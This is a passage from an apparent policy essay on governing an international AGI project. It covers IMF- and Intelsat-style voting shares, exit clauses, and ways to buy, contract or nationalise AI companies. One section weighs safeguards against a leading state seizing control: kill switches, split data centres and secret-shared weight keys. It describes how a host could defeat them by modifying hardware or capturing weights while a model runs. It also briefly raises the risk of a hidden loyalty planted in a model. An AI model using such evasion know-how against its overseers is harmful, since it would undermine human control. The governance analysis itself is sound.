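For a laggard that expects to grow, the most important term is the one that sets vote shares when members can't agree on new ones. At the IMF, the old shares continue. Suppose a state supplies 10% of an AI project's compute when it joins and expects to supply 25% five years later. Under the IMF's rules, it would have to ask the leader for more votes, and the leader could refuse while still using the extra chips. If the treaty required votes to be recalculated from contributions every year, the state would get 25% of the votes automatically, and the leader would need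 other members' support to prevent it.

Automatic updates to votes help a lagging state only if it grows by the measure the treaty uses. China's share of the world economy has risen quickly, but its share of AI compute may fall if Huawei continues to lose ground to Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects. Beijing might then prefer fixed votes, or votes that follow GDP. The measure matters to the leader too. The United States would lose votes if the IMF applied its formula strictly, but an older calculation by Steil and Walker of the Council on Foreign Relations found that it would gain votes if they were based on GDP alone. The BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, have asked for a new formula weighted by output and purchasing power, according to TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*.

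A leader might accept a shrinking share of the votes if it keeps its veto. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has lowered its share of IMF votes over time, which made room for new members and reduced what it had to pay, while protecting its power to block major decisions. Its share of Intelsat also fell as other countries used the system more. An AI treaty could similarly let the American share of votes fall from 75% to 40% as other countries bought chips. The United States could still block any decision that needed two thirds of the votes, but it could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone.

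The IMF also shows that a leader may turn down money to keep its influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has willingly paid more into the parts of the international financial institutions where payments bring few or no extra votes. It adds that giving China more votes could raise more money for the institutions' core funds. A shared AI project short of money for its next training run could face the same choice.

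A lagging state that can't get more votes in an institution can build a rival one. The Congressional Research Service says observers widely credit China's frustration with its IMF voting share as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. China has 26.4% of the votes there, and because the bank's biggest decisions need three quarters, it has a veto like the American one at the IMF. China was able to build a rival lender while remaining an IMF member, but under an AI monopoly, a member that wanted to build its own frontier model would have to leave or break the treaty.

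### Votes by compute

If an AI project gave each member votes in proportion to its compute, the United States would have 75% of the votes, China 15% and the EU 5%, based on Abecassis and colleagues' estimates for 2025. The rest of the world, which for simplicity votes as one bloc, would have the remaining 5%.

The IMF's exponent of 0.95 would lower the American share only from 75% to 73%. Members that wanted a bigger change could use an exponent of 0.5, the square root. The square roots of 75, 15, 5 and 5 are about 8.66, 3.87, 2.24 and 2.24, which add up to about 17. Dividing each by the total gives the United States 51% of the votes, China 23%, and the EU and the rest 13% each.

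| Share needed to pass | Votes by compute (75, 15, 5, 5) | Votes by square root (51, 23, 13, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one half | The United States passes decisions alone | The United States passes decisions alone, by less than one point |
| Two thirds | The United States passes decisions alone | The United States has a veto, and needs either China or both of the others |
| 85% | The United States has a veto, and needs either China or both of the others | The United States and China each have a veto, and need one of the others |

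Using square roots to set votes therefore makes no difference to ordinary decisions here, because the American share stays just above half. It matters only for decisions that need a larger majority. China gets a veto only with square roots and an 85% threshold. If votes are proportional to compute, China has 15% and the other members have exactly the 85% they need to pass a decision without it, so China would need slightly more, such as 15.1%, to block one.

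Members would argue about how to count chips, because so much would depend on a fraction of a point. China would have a particular difficulty because it would have to declare its smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of its total, to receive votes for them.

Under square-root voting, members can also gain votes by splitting up. If the rest of the world joined as five countries with 1% of compute each, their combined share of the votes would rise from 13% to 25%, and the American share would fall to 44%. The EU could gain even more if its members voted separately. With its chips spread evenly over all 27, they would have 44% of the votes and the United States only 33%. The United States would presumably insist that the EU vote as one. It might also prefer an exponent closer to the IMF's, under which members gain little by splitting.

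### Vote share and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. With 75% of the votes and a simple majority rule, the United States would decide everything, and the other members' 25% would give them no power over the outcome. Steil and Walker make a similar point about the IMF, where more American votes would change little because the United States already has a veto.

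In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure voting power. For each member, the Banzhaf index counts the combinations of members that could pass a decision but would fail without that member. A member's power is its count divided by the total for all members.

If votes are allocated by compute and a decision needs 85% of them, five combinations can pass one: the United States and China; those two with the EU; those two with the rest; the United States with the EU and the rest; and all four. The United States is essential in all five, China in three, and the EU and the rest in one each. Measured by share of these ten essential roles, the United States has 50% of the voting power, China 30%, and the EU and the rest 10% each. If votes are instead proportional to the square root of compute, with the same threshold, the United States and China each have 37.5% of the power,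 although the United States has more than twice as many votes as China.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some are allies and others are rivals. It also leaves out influence that doesn't come from votes. The Congressional Research Service cites studies suggesting that American allies tend to receive more favourable IMF programmes. It also reports allegations that Chinese officials pressed the World Bank to improve China's rating in a key publication and blocked a report on Chinese state-owned companies.

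Small members gain more real influence from a *double majority*, which requires both a share of the votes and a share of the members. Suppose a decision needs more than half of the compute votes and three of the four members. The United States is still essential, but now it has to persuade two other members. Its power falls from 100% to 40%, and each of the other three has 20%, including the EU, which has only 5% of the chips.

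The 2010 IMF reform needed a double majority of this kind. The IMF had 188 members at the time, so the reform would have failed if 76 of them had refused, even though 76 countries of Andorra's size would have had only about 3.4% of the votes. A double majority protects weak members, but it also lets a group that pays almost nothing block everyone else, and it gives large members a reason to recruit friendly small ones. A leader that pays for most of an AI project is unlikely to accept a double majority for every decision, but it might accept one for a short list of decisions that the other members fear most.

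### Who would control "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal takes that approach and ties votes to equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries that stop frontier training share a reserved 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale. A simple majority decides most questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the AI's aims, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes. It's unclear whether the United States could pass them alone. It would hold 52% of the equity, but its share of the votes could be larger because companies may buy equity without receiving votes. It's also unclear whether countries in the reserved block may vote. They hold equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as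 a benefit of membership, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board.

| Who votes besides the nine founders | Voting equity | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| The reserved block, and countries that buy all the shares for sale | 100 | 52% |
| Only countries that buy all the shares for sale | 90 | 57.8% |
| Only the reserved block | 77 | 67.5% |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% |

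In the last two cases, the United States passes the two-thirds test by itself. The third case doesn't require companies to buy anything. Forethought would sell the 23% in stages, so the voting equity is 77 points before the first sale, and the United States could have 67.5% of it on the first day. Its share would drop below two thirds only once countries had bought more than one of the 23 points. By then the project might already have made some of the decisions it would need to make first, including choosing its company and setting the limits on the AI's aims.

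The sale of shares isn't on the draft's list of major decisions, so a simple majority could presumably decide when to offer them and at what price. The United States has that majority, and could delay sales or time them to suit companies. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most of those are American. Turning away a willing country would be a major decision, but that doesn't protect the country if the United States can pass major decisions alone.

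The remaining safeguard would be that two thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of those eight could block a decision. The four intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could therefore block one on their own, and so could the four chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

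If the United States has enough votes on its own but also needs the agreement of five of the eight other founders, the Banzhaf index gives it 25% of the power and each of the others about 9%. New Zealand would gain the most from this rule. If the eight divided their 15% share according to national income, New Zealand would have about 0.2% of the equity, too little for a seat on the board, yet its agreement would count as much as Japan's.

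In practice, the United States would often get its way because the founders are allies. If each of the other founders independently supported it 70% of the time, it would win about 81% of major decisions. If the others had formed a coalition beforehand, as MacAskill recommends, their votes would no longer be independent, and they could bargain as a group over the decisions that mattered to them.

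The founders' requirement appears in the proposal but not in the draft treaty in its appendix. The draft requires only a two-thirds share of the votes, without specifying whether that means two thirds of all equity, of all equity with voting rights, or of all votes cast. If negotiators copied the appendix, the United States might be able to amend the treaty by itself and remove any other protections in it. The omission is probably an oversight, but it should warn lagging states that their protections can depend on a single clause.

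Requiring votes equal to two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, would stop the United States from passing major decisions alone, but it could also paralyse the project. If the reserved block had no votes and nobody had yet bought shares, the nine founders would together have 67%, barely more than the 66.7% they needed, so almost any founder could block every major decision. It would be simpler to put the founders' requirement in the treaty and let it be changed or removed only if more than six founders agreed.

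### Where the IMF is a poor model

The countries that provide most of the IMF's money would also bear most of the losses if borrowers didn't repay, which is one justification for giving them more votes. A misaligned AI, however, could harm people in countries that contributed no money or chips. The nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI" are home to roughly 9% of the world's population. The other 91% would share the risk of a catastrophe, but their countries would have no real say in ordinary decisions, even if they bought shares. Contribution is therefore a better basis for dividing profits than for deciding how much danger to accept.

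The IMF also distributes money, which it can count and often recover. If it lends too much to one country, it can lend less next time. Nobody can recall model weights after releasing them, so a voting rule that works well enough for loans may be too loose for deciding whether to release weights.

A high threshold, however, makes the outcome of a failed vote more likely, and that outcome isn't always the cautious one. Requiring 85% to release weights helps keep them secret, but requiring 85% to stop a dangerous training run helps keep it running. With the square-root votes, China and the EU together have about 36%, so they could block a new stage of training if each stage needed approval from two thirds. If training instead continued unless two thirds voted to stop it, the United States could keep it going alone.

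Members that fear an accident should therefore make it easier to halt training than to continue it. This also makes halts easier to abuse, since a member could use one to delay the project while its own companies catch up. Members could reduce this abuse by making each halt expire after two months unless a majority renewed it. With 51% of the votes, though, the United States could end every halt at its first renewal, so renewal should require a majority of members, each with one vote.

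States that are excluded or given too little voting weight will call the result illegitimate. Boston University quotes the Intergovernmental Group of 24, which represents developing countries, as complaining that their underrepresentation undermines the IMF's "legitimacy and credibility". According to the Congressional Research Service, developing countries may be less willing to borrow from the IMF or take its advice if they think Western countries dominate it. Western countries can also distrust a non-Western leading member. Canada indefinitely suspended its participation in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after the bank's Canadian head of communications resigned in 2023 and claimed that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank.

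The IMF has survived complaints about its legitimacy. Its members have argued over votes for decades, and by April 2026 its ministerial committee had failed to agree on a joint statement at eight meetings, but countries still join and borrow. Many stay because they have no better place to borrow in a crisis. A lagging state with no frontier programme might tolerate an unfair vote in an AI project for the same reason. China could refuse to join and keep building its own models, so a voting rule like the IMF's is least likely to satisfy China, the state whose restraint the project needs most.

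## Interim terms, exit and promises that hold

States that cannot agree on permanent voting shares can agree to temporary ones and promise to renegotiate. That promise may have little effect, since a leading state can hold on to old shares for a long time, as in the IMF. But in Intelsat, the United States started with a majority of the votes in 1964 and lost it under the final terms, which took effect in 1973.

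| Term | Interim, from 1964 | Final, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61% at first, always more than half | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager | COMSAT, the American company | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Members' separate regional systems | Forbidden | Allowed after a review |
| Assembly of governments | None | One vote per country |

### How the interim votes worked

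Forethought puts the initial US share of the votes at 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists an initial share of 61.0%, which fits the guaranteed minimum better. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The US share could therefore fall to 83% of 61%, or 50.6%, whereas a 60.1% share could have fallen to 49.9%, below a majority.

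Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, required more than a majority. The supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States also needed some European votes. If members had not agreed on some of these matters after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, and the United States needed only those three allies. American negotiators had insisted on including the three as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought.

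### Why both sides accepted the trade

American officials expected their bargaining position to weaken. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". Only the United States had launched communications satellites, and European countries would need several years to launch any with their own rockets. According to the paper, the Europeans were likely to demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim system.

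Early control was also worth more to Washington than later control. It wanted a quick success in the space race, and a working system before new transatlantic telephone cables took the traffic. It also wanted to choose the type of satellite. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. Washington preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because poor countries could use them with simpler stations. Once members had built their stations around that design, Washington needed a majority less. It gave up later influence, which it expected to lose anyway, in return for influence while the main choices were still open.

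Europe accepted because it could not yet build a competing system. Its first launcher, Ariane, did not fly until 1979. European governments could have leased channels instead, which the State Department thought would be easier to negotiate and would leave the United States with the most control. Investing gave them votes, technical information and a place in the later talks, when they expected to be stronger. They also bargained together. COMSAT wanted to deal with them one at a time, but Chayes warned in March 1964, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, that this might be impossible. The Europeans had written that they were "determined to negotiate in common".

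The treaty gave them little protection against delay. The target date for final terms was January 1970, but the interim terms would continue until the final ones took effect, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years. Its opening position was also close to the old arrangements. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, proposed keeping COMSAT as manager "at least for the present" and giving the assembly little importance.

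The talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of them, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that COMSAT's managers recognised that Intelsat had to evolve. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. COMSAT got six more years as manager, and a promise that Intelsat would afterwards contract work out as far as practicable. The United States wanted a single global system, but conceded that members could set up regional ones. Washburn had reason to present the negotiation as a success, but the concessions were real. The United States could have kept stalling, so it evidently valued a growing organisation more than its majority.

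### If the leader expects its lead to grow

The Intelsat trade worked because the leader gave away something that was losing value. Suppose a project produces benefits worth 100 in each of two periods, and the leader could bargain for 60 in the first. If its lead is shrinking, it might expect only 40 in the second, so it loses nothing by promising to accept 40. If its lead is growing and it could get 85 in the second, it would give up 45 by making the same promise. The other members could not make up for that even by giving it their entire 40 from the first period.

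Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance will increase. That is a serious problem for an AI project, because the chip suppliers' threat is strongest before the data centres are full, and an intelligence explosion could widen a modest lead within months. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's AGI proposal also sets up interim arrangements. Members would agree final ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The smaller founders could therefore have to renegotiate with a United States that already had AGI and no longer needed their machines.

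The weaker states would do better to fix the final terms at the start. For example, the treaty could lower the American share from 52% to 40% on a set date unless two thirds of the founders voted to postpone the change. Delay would then favour them. An expiry date for the whole treaty would be much less useful, because a leader with AGI might be happy to see it end. But the United States would demand something in return for accepting an automatic reduction, and if it expected to be far ahead by the set date, it might refuse whatever the others could offer.

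### What exit rights do

A state has less to fear from joining if it can leave later. Suppose membership is worth 20 to a state if the other members keep their promises, but only 5 if they break them and the state cannot leave. If it could instead leave with its share of the assets, it would get 10. At a 30% chance of broken promises, the right to leave raises the expected value of joining from 15.5 to 17.

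The same right makes everyone else's membership less binding. If this state would lose 10 from a major partner's departure, and the partner can leave only because of the exit right, a 15% chance of that departure cancels the gain of 1.5. A small state might therefore want exit to be easy for itself and difficult for the leader.

A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice if it paid what it owed and a share of future costs from contracts already signed. If the two sides could not agree on the sum, Intelsat's committee decided it. Members had a free licence to use inventions from Intelsat's contracts, but only for Intelsat's own satellite system, so a state could not legally leave and use them to build a competitor. The licence also excluded rocket technology.

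The right to set up regional systems was a partial exit, since a country could build its own satellites and remain a member. Intelsat would review whether a proposed system would do it significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. Europe had wanted this freedom, although it still relied on American rockets. A US State Department document describes a promise to launch European satellites if Intelsat had made no finding against them, even if the United States had voted against them. The leader can also use an exit that laggards win for their own protection, as the United States later did. By 1985 US regulators had approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat objected.

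### ITER and the F-35

The United States left ITER in 1999, after Congress refused to keep paying for the design work. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and designed a smaller machine at about half the cost. The United States returned in 2003, in time for the decision on where to build the machine. It had missed the redesign but otherwise lost little by leaving.

The ITER agreement of 2006 made it harder and more expensive for another member to leave. No member can give notice to leave during the first ten years, and the host can never leave. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. These rules don't stop a government from paying late or too little, as the US Congress has done in some years.

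ITER survived the American departure because the remaining members had the money and skills to continue. A shared AI project might not, since most of the chips and the leading companies are American. New Zealand could leave without disrupting the plan. The other members of an AI treaty would therefore need the United States to stay more than ITER's members did, but they would have less power to keep it in.

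A state can also lose its place against its will. Turkey joined the F-35 fighter programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its firms made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it received Russian S-400 air defence missiles. The United States removed it from the programme within days, arguing that Russia could use the missile system to learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion. The jets already built for it stayed in the United States, and it spent years asking for the jets or its money back.

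Making parts gave Turkey little protection against expulsion. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on moving the work to other suppliers, a small sum in a programme costing hundreds of billions. An AI project could similarly replace a supplier of cooling systems, but it could not replace ASML this way. Turkey was also vulnerable because the United States had the aircraft. A state that pays for AI but holds neither data centres nor keys would be in the same position if it were expelled. The American concern was reasonable, so a treaty should allow expulsion for a serious security breach. But the treaty should not let the leader make that decision alone, and it should require the project to repay the expelled member.

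### What an AI exit clause must settle

The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal has no exit clause. Members might want to postpone the subject, as Intelsat's founders partly did. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969) noted that the interim agreements did not settle the rights of members that stayed out of the final ones. In an AI project, the leader might have AGI by the time anyone discovered a similar gap. The rules below are one possible set.

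| Question | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the model weights? | The project. The departing state may keep using models already released | The state may have made a secret copy |
| Who keeps the data centres? | The host may buy out the others, but only after removing the project's models | The host controls the site |
| Where do the staff go? | They may go home, but not work on frontier training for a year | They cannot forget what they learned |
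| May the state train alone? | Not above the treaty's limit for two years, with inspectors still present | The state can expel the inspectors |
| How much notice? | One year, without access to new research | The state may stop cooperating at once |

Three months' notice suited a satellite network but would be too short for a shared AI project, because a member that had closed its own AI programme could not order chips, build a data centre and recruit a team in that time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. A longer notice period might not have stopped North Korea, but it would have given other states more time while the country was clearly still bound by the treaty.

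A state that must give a year's notice before leaving could spend that year copying the project's methods. It should therefore lose access to new research when it gives notice, while remaining bound by the training limit. These rules protect the project but also penalize a member that leaves because others cheated. An independent panel could grant such a member its money back, its share of the chips and the right to start training immediately. Without that exception, the leader could break its promises and then use the exit clause to keep the members it wronged from competing.

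### Data centres in several countries

Forethought's proposal includes three physical protections against a leader that breaks away with AGI. One is to put half the project's computing in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the United States seized the sites on its territory, the others would still have an equal amount of computing.

Governments could do this now. Companies already build large data centres in many countries, and Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several sites in 2023. Splitting one training run between continents is harder, but members could train at one site and run the finished models at the others.

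The United States, as host, can defeat the arrangement by taking over the sites on its soil. It would then control its half alone, while the other eight founders would have to coordinate theirs. If those eight shared their half equally, each would have about 6% of the total. The United States could also requisition chips that American companies use for other work. Geographic division therefore works best if the other members agree beforehand to pool their sites after a breach, and if each of those sites has a recent copy of the AI.

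### Shutdown switches

As another protection, the leader of any founding state could use a kill switch to turn off the data centres if the United States tried to take sole control.

A simple switch that cuts the power is easy to build, but the host could disconnect it. In a stronger design, the chips would stop working unless they regularly received new, digitally signed permission from the founders, so cutting the connection would stop the chips. Parts of this technology exist, since many chips can already check that their software carries a valid signature. But nobody has publicly shown a complete system that could withstand a government with physical control of a large data centre and months to work on it. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches and argued against adding them.

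A host could try to modify the hardware, or order an American chip designer to help. It could also copy the AI to ordinary chips outside the project, because stopping a data centre doesn't erase copies elsewhere. The switches would still be useful if they delayed a takeover long enough for other governments to notice and respond.

They also create a risk of unnecessary shutdowns. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance of wrongly using its switch in a year, there would be about a 17% chance of at least one shutdown. Requiring two founders to act together would cut that to about 1.3%. But it would also weaken the project's defence against a leader that wanted to break away, because the leader would have to stop only seven of the other eight founders from acting, instead of all eight.

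### Weights that open with two thirds of the keys

Forethought's remaining protection is to encrypt the model weights, "if technically feasible", so that six of the nine founders must cooperate to open them. The method, called *secret sharing*, dates from 1979. In a simple version, the secret key is the point where a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis. Two points on the line are enough to draw it and find the key. One point gives no information about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six of the nine founders, each would hold one point on a curve that takes six points to determine.

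The organisation that manages internet domain names already uses this method to protect a backup of its most important key, which takes five of seven keyholders to recover. The method protects a stored file very well. But an AI has to use its weights to run, and ordinary chips can only calculate with them once they are decrypted. During training, the weights also change constantly, and researchers need to work with them.

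Some processors, including Nvidia's, can decrypt data inside a protected area that the data centre's operator is not supposed to be able to read. This is much better than no protection against a dishonest employee, but it is doubtful protection against a host government, because researchers showed in 2025 that they could break several of these systems with physical access and cheap equipment. It is also possible to compute on data that stays encrypted, but the methods are still far too slow for a frontier model.

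A host could therefore try to capture the weights while the model was running, or keep an unlocked model running without asking for the keys again. It could also hire the project's researchers and train a new model. Keys are most useful for models that the members have finished but not yet deployed. Even then, any four founders could keep a model locked by refusing to cooperate, and if they destroyed their keys, nobody could unlock it.

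### How reliable the protections must be

These protections need not be perfect if the leader is doing well inside the project. Suppose membership is worth 70 to the leader, sole control is worth 100, and a failed takeover would leave it with 20. It should break away only if it thinks its chance of success is above 62.5%. If sole control were instead worth 500, because AGI let it dominate every other state, a chance of just over 10% would be enough. The protections therefore have to be most reliable when the technology is most powerful, which is also when the leader would have an extremely capable AI to help defeat them.

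### Promises after an overwhelming lead

The most secure benefits are those the leader has already delivered. Once Canada has received a payment or learned a training method, the United States cannot undo that by changing its mind. Chips in Canada are a little less secure, since an overwhelmingly strong state might seize or disable them. Votes and future profits are less secure still, because they depend on the leader continuing to recognise them. Smaller founders should therefore ask for some benefits early, even if a promise of later profits looks more generous.

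Threats of retaliation would become much less effective. A leading state with AGI and enough chips might not care whether the Netherlands stopped shipping chipmaking machines. Nuclear weapons could deter it for longer, but Britain is the only one of the eight smaller founders that has them, and better American defences might eventually weaken this deterrent too. The leading state's own courts and legislature could still hold its government to the treaty, unless AI had let the government escape their control as well.

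The project could also try to design the AI to uphold the promise. Under Forethought's draft, members would set limits on the AI's aims, for example to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. An AI that refused to help one founder cheat the others would protect the treaty when outside enforcement was failing. But developers cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they choose (see the argument about misalignment). Members would also have to check that nobody had hidden a different loyalty in the model, and whoever captured the weights might retrain it to remove the limits.

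A leading state may keep some promises because they would cost it little relative to its gains. Forethought points out that agreement is easier when even a small fraction of the benefits would be enormous. If AGI made the United States a hundred times richer, paying 10% of the gain to others would still leave it about ninety times richer. It might pay to earn goodwill, or because its citizens thought it right. This reasoning is weaker for votes, since a leader that let other states block a decision could lose something that extra wealth would not replace.

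## Private companies that own the frontier

Governments sign treaties, but private companies own nearly everything that a shared project would need from the leading state. American AI developers hold the model weights, keep their training methods secret, and own or rent the chips, and their researchers can resign at any time. To keep a promise to give Japan a copy of the best American model, the US government would first have to buy the model, seize it, or persuade its owner to share it.

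The companies therefore have their own participation constraint. In the medium-gap case of the bargaining model, the leader expects 68 from a race. Suppose the companies' owners would get 40 of that as profit, and the rest of the country would get 28 through taxes, security and better services. The leader would get 73 from the best deal the laggard would accept. If the owners got only 20 of that, they would fight the project. The rest of the country would get 53, so it could pay the owners another 20 and still have 33, more than it would get from a race. But the owners would want their money at once, and the country would receive the gains only if the project succeeded.

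### What the companies would cost

Anthropic was worth roughly $900 billion in June 2026, judging by Semafor's comparison of it with Mistral. Under MacAskill's plan, the eight smaller founders would contribute $150 billion, enough to buy about a sixth of the company. Investors valued Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than $3 trillion in late 2025. A buyer would also have to keep investing. Five American companies expected to spend $700 billion or more on capital projects in 2026, which is about a tenth of what the US federal government spends in a year.

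Anthropic's owners might refuse $900 billion. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, has made a profit two quarters in a row and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. The company has reason to exaggerate before a share sale, but an owner who expects it to win even a tenth of that market will want far more than the current price. A government could push the price down by banning frontier training outside the project before buying the company, though the owners would then probably sue for the difference.

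### Ways to bring a company in

The simplest route is a contract, which MacAskill proposes. A US agency can hire a developer with money that Congress has approved, and the winner would probably be glad to become the only legal frontier developer. Its rivals would have to stop training frontier models, so they would lobby against the ban and might claim in court that it took their property without compensation. American courts seldom accept that claim when a business keeps much of its value, and the rivals could still sell their existing models, but a lawsuit could delay the project for months. The contract would also have to settle who owns the methods that the winner brings to the project and improves with the members' money.

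Washington could instead buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants it had already awarded, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Such a stake brings a share of the profits but little control. A *golden share* gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however little the holder has invested. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. An AI developer would agree to one only if it needed similar permission. Even then, the government could use its veto to stop the company from selling its weights, but not to make its engineers teach anyone how to train a model.

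Regulation has the same limit, because a regulator can stop a company from training a model but can't make it train one for someone else. Congress could require a licence for large training runs, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block the release of models that fail outside tests, much as it grounds unsafe aircraft. The companies might not resist much, since several have asked for federal rules. But these powers suit an inspection agency better than a joint developer.

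Compulsory orders are the fastest way for a government to direct companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the powers that the US government already uses on arms makers. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can force companies to disclose their capabilities and to fill government orders first. Other rules control what companies may share with foreigners. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied when officials restricted their newest models in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But all these orders served to keep technology at home or to supply the US government. A president who used them to send technology abroad could expect a court challenge.

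Congress could also nationalise a developer. The Constitution would require the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means the market price. A president can't nationalise a company without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under an act of Congress, and the government paid their owners a rent based on average earnings over three earlier years. AI companies have only begun to make profits, so that formula would pay their owners very little, and the owners would fight it. The government also can't force researchers to stay.

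Bostrom thinks AI companies may nevertheless be easier to nationalise than arms makers. Arms makers protect themselves partly by spreading their factories across politically important districts. AI companies employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for lost jobs. A sudden, enormous profit would make them even more tempting to nationalise.

### How China's position differs

China's frontier developers are mostly private companies too, but Beijing can direct them much more easily. In 2020 regulators stopped a record share sale by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The next year a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Chinese courts are also unlikely to overrule the Communist Party's leaders the way the US Supreme Court overruled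 Truman.

Beijing could therefore bring its companies into a shared project faster and more cheaply than Washington could, but its partners would have more trouble checking that it had done so. If an American developer broke the treaty, an employee, a newspaper or a shareholder's lawsuit might expose it, and China has far fewer such checks. An American president might sign in good faith and then lose in Congress or in court, while a Chinese leader might sign and secretly tell a company to continue its own work. Chinese developers have also published the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing can't take those back.

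### COMSAT

The US government has created a private company for an international project before. John F. Kennedy told Congress in May 1961 that he wanted a global satellite system, and his officials then argued over who should own it. According to Forethought, the Defense Department favoured private ownership because it expected a public system to need slow legislation. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments itself, and the Justice Department wanted it because it feared a monopoly. The officials settled on a private company under government influence, COMSAT, which Congress set up in August 1962.

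Telecommunications companies received half of COMSAT's shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six of the fifteen directors, and the US president appointed the other three. The law also let him supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments. AT&T became the largest shareholder with about 29%, so it profited from the system without controlling it.

The government expected that AT&T, left alone, would build a monopoly serving only developed countries, wasting a chance to win over poorer countries during the Cold War. The State Department did not want a company negotiating directly with foreign governments about such a sensitive matter. The armed forces disliked AT&T's choice of orbit because they wanted portable ground stations.

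AT&T had much less to lose than an AI developer would. It had launched Telstar, its first experimental communications satellite, only a month before the law passed, and its profits came from telephones, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have no business besides AI. AT&T also depended on the government's rockets and had paid NASA to launch Telstar. In AI, governments lag behind the companies. Bostrom notes that no national government is publicly known to run a frontier project.

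The other problem is the developers' size. COMSAT's share sale raised about $2 billion in today's money, and Anthropic alone is worth about 450 times that. Suppose Congress merged three developers worth $900 billion each into a COMSAT for AI and sold another $300 billion of shares to the public. The developers' old owners would still hold 90% of the shares, so government influence would have to come from the law that created the company and from directors the president appointed.

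### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave the companies in private hands and let the rest of the world buy shares in them. He calls this *open global investment* and considers the present situation an imperfect version of it. He does not claim great confidence in the idea, but thinks it should be compared with proposals for a CERN or an Intelsat for AI.

In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The US government keeps its power to regulate the company, vet its staff and halt unsafe work. It promises not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some of the data centres are abroad, so that other governments could seize them if the US broke these promises. The US government might also help AGI Corp stay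 ahead by subsidising it, hindering its competitors and letting it buy them. Another version has several such companies, which is closer to today's industry.

The plan meets each side's participation constraint through ordinary trade. Norway's sovereign wealth fund buys shares only if it thinks they are worth the price, and the existing owners sell only if they think the price is high enough. The United States keeps the company, the taxes it pays and authority over it. Nobody has to negotiate a voting formula or wait for a parliament to ratify anything, and a country that changes its mind can sell its shares.

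Shares might also make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a margin of 0.70 faces a 30% chance of disaster when its rival gains nothing from the leader's success. If the rival owned 20% of the leader's prize, the rival would have less reason to cut corners on safety to overtake the leader. The leader could then raise its safety level from 0.70 to 0.70/0.8, or about 0.88, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 12%.

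Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership around the world has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project would have one of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. This comparison leaves out international projects such as MacAskill's, in which a tenth of the equity would be set aside for other countries.

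### What shares cannot do

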